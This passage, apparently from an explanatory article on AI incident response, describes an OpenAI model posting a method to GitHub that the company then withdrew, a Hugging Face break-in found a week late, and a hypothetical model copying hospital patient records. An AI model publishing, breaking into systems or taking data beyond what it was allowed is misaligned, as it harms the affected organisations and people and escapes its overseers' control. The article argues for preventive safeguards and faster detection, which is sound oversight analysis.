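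Published knowledge is just as hard to withdraw. OpenAI quickly closed the post that its model had made on GitHub, but several participants in the public project had already read it. According to OpenAI, six later record-setting entries cited the method. A rival company's model, Claude Opus 4.7, wrote one of the entries that built on it. This method was a harmless improvement in adjusting the speed of learning, but a method for breaking into a common operating system would have spread in the same way, and deleting the original post would not have stopped it.

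Harm can also be complete before anyone starts a rollback. Roughly,

damage = damage per hour × (hours to notice + hours to stop)

Fortune reported that OpenAI didn't learn of the Hugging Face break-in until a week after it happened. The company can now stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, but that helps little if the order comes a week late. Faster detection would help more, but it won't always be enough. If a model can copy a hospital's patient records in ten minutes, an alert half an hour later comes too late, and the company needs a safeguard that blocks the copying before it starts.
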